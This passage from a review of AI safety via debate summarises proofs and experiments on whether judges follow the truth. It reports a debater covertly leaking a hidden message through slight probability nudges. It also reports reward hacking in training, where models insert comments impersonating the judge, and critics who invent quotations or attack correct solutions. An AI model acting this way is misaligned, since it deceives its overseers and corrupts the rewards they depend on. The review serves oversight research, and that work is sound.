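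They modelled this in the version of doubly-efficient debate that uses probabilities. The opponent estimates the same probabilities by sampling, so it has to allow for small differences. A debater with a hidden aim can nudge every figure slightly in one direction, depending on what it wants to convey. A small enough nudge barely changes the debater's chance of winning. But the information conveyed grows with the number of steps and the square of the nudge, until the transcript reveals a substantial share of the hidden message.

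The nudges in the proof are tiny, at most 1/2,400 even in the most favourable case the theorem covers. At that size, ignoring constant factors, the debater would need nearly six million steps to convey most of a yes-or-no message. The proof also measures what an observer could infer from the transcript, not what a human judge would believe. Choosing which true facts to mention, as in the bridge example, might influence people much faster, but the theorem does not measure that.

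Holland and colleagues offer a partial fix that lets the opponent challenge a steady drift across many steps. Averaging over 100 steps reveals nudges about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single step, but it gives the judge more work. Doubly-efficient debate still gives the right verdict in their model, but its guarantee does not cover what else the judge picks up along the way. They did not analyse prover-estimator debate, where Alice also chooses which subclaims the judge sees.

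## Whether judges follow the truth: experiments at NYU, Google DeepMind and elsewhere

The proofs about debate assume a judge who usually settles the last disputed step correctly. Since 2022, researchers have been testing whether real judges can do this, using questions to which the researchers already know the answers. Most of the experiments give one debater the right answer to defend and the other a wrong one, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

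The experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser tries to convince the judge of an answer that is right in only half of the sessions. The adviser stands in for an AI system that has learned to sound right to people who cannot check it. Consultancy is a weak baseline, because a judge who believes every adviser scores only 50%. If judges are more accurate with debate, that shows that adding an opponent helps, but not that they do better than they would alone. Some experiments therefore also measure judges' accuracy without help.

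### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In many of the experiments, the debaters can read a long text that the judge cannot see. The early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew the text write one case for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both cases did not help people who had not read the full text. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counterarguments, but people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

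Longer debates between practised debaters worked better. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University (NYU), 12 of them from its debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had verified, and could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

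The judges' mistakes suggest that debate's advantage over consultancy would grow with the skill of the debaters and advisers. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which should happen less often with more skilled debaters. In consultancy, 52% of the errors came from advisers obscuring the relevant evidence, which more skilled advisers should manage more often. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate did no better than consultancy.

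A year later, debate between stronger models did improve judges' accuracy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debate questions about the same kind of story for three rounds. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. For language-model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about three-fifths of the gap between that score and the 48% with no help.

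Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. In one method, a debater wrote up to 16 versions of an argument and submitted the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. That second model could not see the story. The results were what debate's supporters would hope for. As debaters became more persuasive, the advantage of defending the right answer grew and judges became more accurate. In consultancy, judges became less accurate with more persuasive advisers.

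Verified quotations may account for much of the result. A tool marked quotations that exactly matched the story, and the judge was told to trust only those. A story usually contains more lines that support the right answer than lines that support a wrong one, so the honest debater has more good quotations to choose from. Picking the most persuasive of 16 arguments may often mean picking the one with the best quotation. Few disputes outside the laboratory come with a complete and trusted record that software can search. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments.

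The finding about consultancy also has a weakness. The AI judge may have believed most advisers whether they were right or wrong, which would make any alternative to consultancy look good. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a member of the NYU team, apparently speaking of this experiment, said that the judge believed the adviser about 90% of the time. A judge that believed 94% of the right advisers and 86% of the wrong ones would score 54%, exactly the accuracy that Khan and colleagues measured.

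The NYU team then trained a better-calibrated judge and went beyond picking the best of several arguments by training models to win debates about long texts (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). Judges answered more accurately when the debaters had this training. Training advisers to persuade without an opponent produced no such improvement, although it did not clearly make judges less accurate.

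### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions. Some sets involved an article that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Others covered subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters did and a quotation checker would be no use. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

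When the article was hidden from the judge, debate beat both consultancy and the judge's unaided answer, except for the weakest judge. But all the judges did best when the researchers gave them the article. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate still beat consultancy but was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 improved significantly with a debate, but Gemini Pro 1.0 did not. The weakest judge did worse after a debate than alone, as did the judge that matched the debaters. Extra rounds made no significant difference. Stronger debaters raised accuracy less consistently than in the story experiments, with no clear trend on questions without a hidden text, as one would expect if much of debate's benefit had come from quotations.

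Kenton and colleagues also looked at sessions where the adviser defended the answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to how people would use such a system. Judges believed the adviser about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges caught many more of its errors but also rejected more of its right answers.

The team later fixed a bug in this analysis, and the corrected results showed that judges were more accurate overall with a single adviser than with debate. But the more accurate method is not necessarily better for training. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time. A judge who always agrees with it is 80% accurate but would reward every mistake. A judge who catches half of the mistakes but also rejects 15% of the right answers is 78% accurate, but would reward only half as many mistakes.

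The NYU group tried to create a much wider gap in ability by asking non-programmers to judge what a short computer program would output. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots with five judges, each pilot consisting of ten debates and ten consultancies. Judges' accuracy was 80% with debate in both pilots, and 100% and then 90% with consultancy. One program counted the sentences beginning with "I" in the input "Hello world". The adviser who had been assigned the wrong answer, 1, defended it by appealing to the program's "abstract" logic, which did not impress the judge.

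The postmortem's author did not consider this a negative result for debate, because the dishonest models were too unpersuasive for the test to be valid. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone. The same problem may have inflated the results of other experiments. Developers train commercial models to be honest, so a model may struggle to defend a false answer because of that training rather than because of debate itself.

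Elasky and colleagues did not tell any model to lie. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. Adding the critic did not help in the other two pairings. There, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions, and the judge checked less for itself once it had the critic's opinion to report.

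Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single criticism produced nearly all of the effect. This fits poorly with the theory that the exchange gradually narrows a dispute to something the judge can check. However, models trained for many rounds might use rebuttals better, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule about when critics help.

### Judges who already have an opinion

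Two experiments tested the worry that a judge's existing beliefs will decide the verdict. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge specific factual claims, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o, with access to reference sources, played both the debaters and the advisers used in consultancy. Debate raised judge accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

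Much of debate's advantage came from keeping people who were already right from being misled. Among those with mainstream views, 22.9% of consultancies turned a correct judgement into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates. Advisers who argued for a false claim to someone who had started out right succeeded about half the time. Debate was less effective at correcting confident errors. Judges who began more than 70% sure of a wrong answer changed their minds in only a third of debates. Sceptics finished 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The team also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

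In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a test with newer debaters and no hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them. Human judges improved from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, they went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

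The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is still not far above guessing. When the final question was about a related claim the debaters had not discussed, the improvement was no longer significant. A weighted vote among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. When similar AI judges discussed a case together, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. This matters because AI judges would have to make most of the judgments in training.

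### Rhetoric, speaking order and fact-checks

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, directly tested whether rhetoric sways judges. Each of 369 people read a debate about a detective story and named the culprit. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent character whom many readers of the story had suspected. In most of the debates, one side also used a rhetorical trick: padding, jargon, a logical fallacy, or early information meant to anchor the reader. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

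No single trick had a significant effect. Liu and colleagues had also discarded debates in which the trick failed to sway any of six AI judges, so a typical trick probably has a smaller effect than they measured. A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the trick, though debate relies on such responses. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so nobody pointed out the fallacy or the padding.

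Readers who correctly identified the side using a trick sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. An opponent might therefore weaken a trick by exposing it. But people may also find faults more readily in an argument they have already rejected.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Readers were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when the honest debater spoke second. However, the experiment used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story, so two of the stories may simply have been easier.

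In a small test in 2026, letting the judge check a few facts led it to make more mistakes. Two copies of Llama 3.3, an open model, debated questions about invented countries, and the judge could not see the text describing the countries. A judge as capable as the debaters chose the dishonest one in 1.9% of debates. When it could put two questions to a fact-checking model, the figure rose to 9.4%. Sometimes the fact-checker wrongly contradicted the honest debater. At other times the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater on the main point. With 20 questions, the judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. A better fact-checker would remove some of these errors, but people also tend to trust speakers who are right about irrelevant points.

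### What training rewards

The detective debates used tricks because the researchers asked for them, but training could also produce such tricks without instructions to do so. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to fool it, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or an opponent.

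In the debate version, a copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge ruled. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Rewarding the model directly for correct answers produced 77.3%, so debate closed nearly half the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing, which is more important because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

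This worked only because the researchers limited criticisms to 150 words. In early trials without this limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer answers. Kenton and colleagues think that training through debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. Even with the limit, critics told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them. Against a deliberately weakened judge, they invented quotations and accused the other side of misreading the question. The Google DeepMind paper also describes a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions likewise improved while the critic won with spurious objections.

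Debate can therefore produce better answers without producing honest debaters. That may be acceptable in mathematics, where a user wants only the solution and can discard the argument. It is less reassuring when a safety case depends on success at debate making the system itself mostly honest.

### Abler debaters and questions of value

None of these experiments used debaters who were far more capable than the judge in every relevant way. In the story experiments, the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and in the mathematics experiment, the judge and the debaters were related models. Carro and colleagues came closer by having Claude Opus 4.5 debate in front of non-experts, but the exchanges were short and the model wasn't trained to win. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions.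 A model with that kind of skill, trained against a particular judge, would be a much harder test of debate than a model prompted to defend a wrong answer.

Questions of value are harder to study because there are no agreed answers to check the judge's decisions against. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions and let models choose a side. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge's described outlook over the one that matched their own prior beliefs, even though they were more persuasive when arguing for what they believed. A debater trying to win has good reason to side with the judge, and if both debaters do so, the judge might never hear the opposing case.

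The study could not measure whether the judges decided well, and any test of Armstrong's question about worlds whose faults nobody can describe would have the same problem. Researchers could still check whether a judge reaches the same verdict when the debaters speak in a different order or frame the question differently, and whether the judge still agrees with that verdict a month later. A judge who failed those checks would be a poor source of training rewards, whatever the right answer was.
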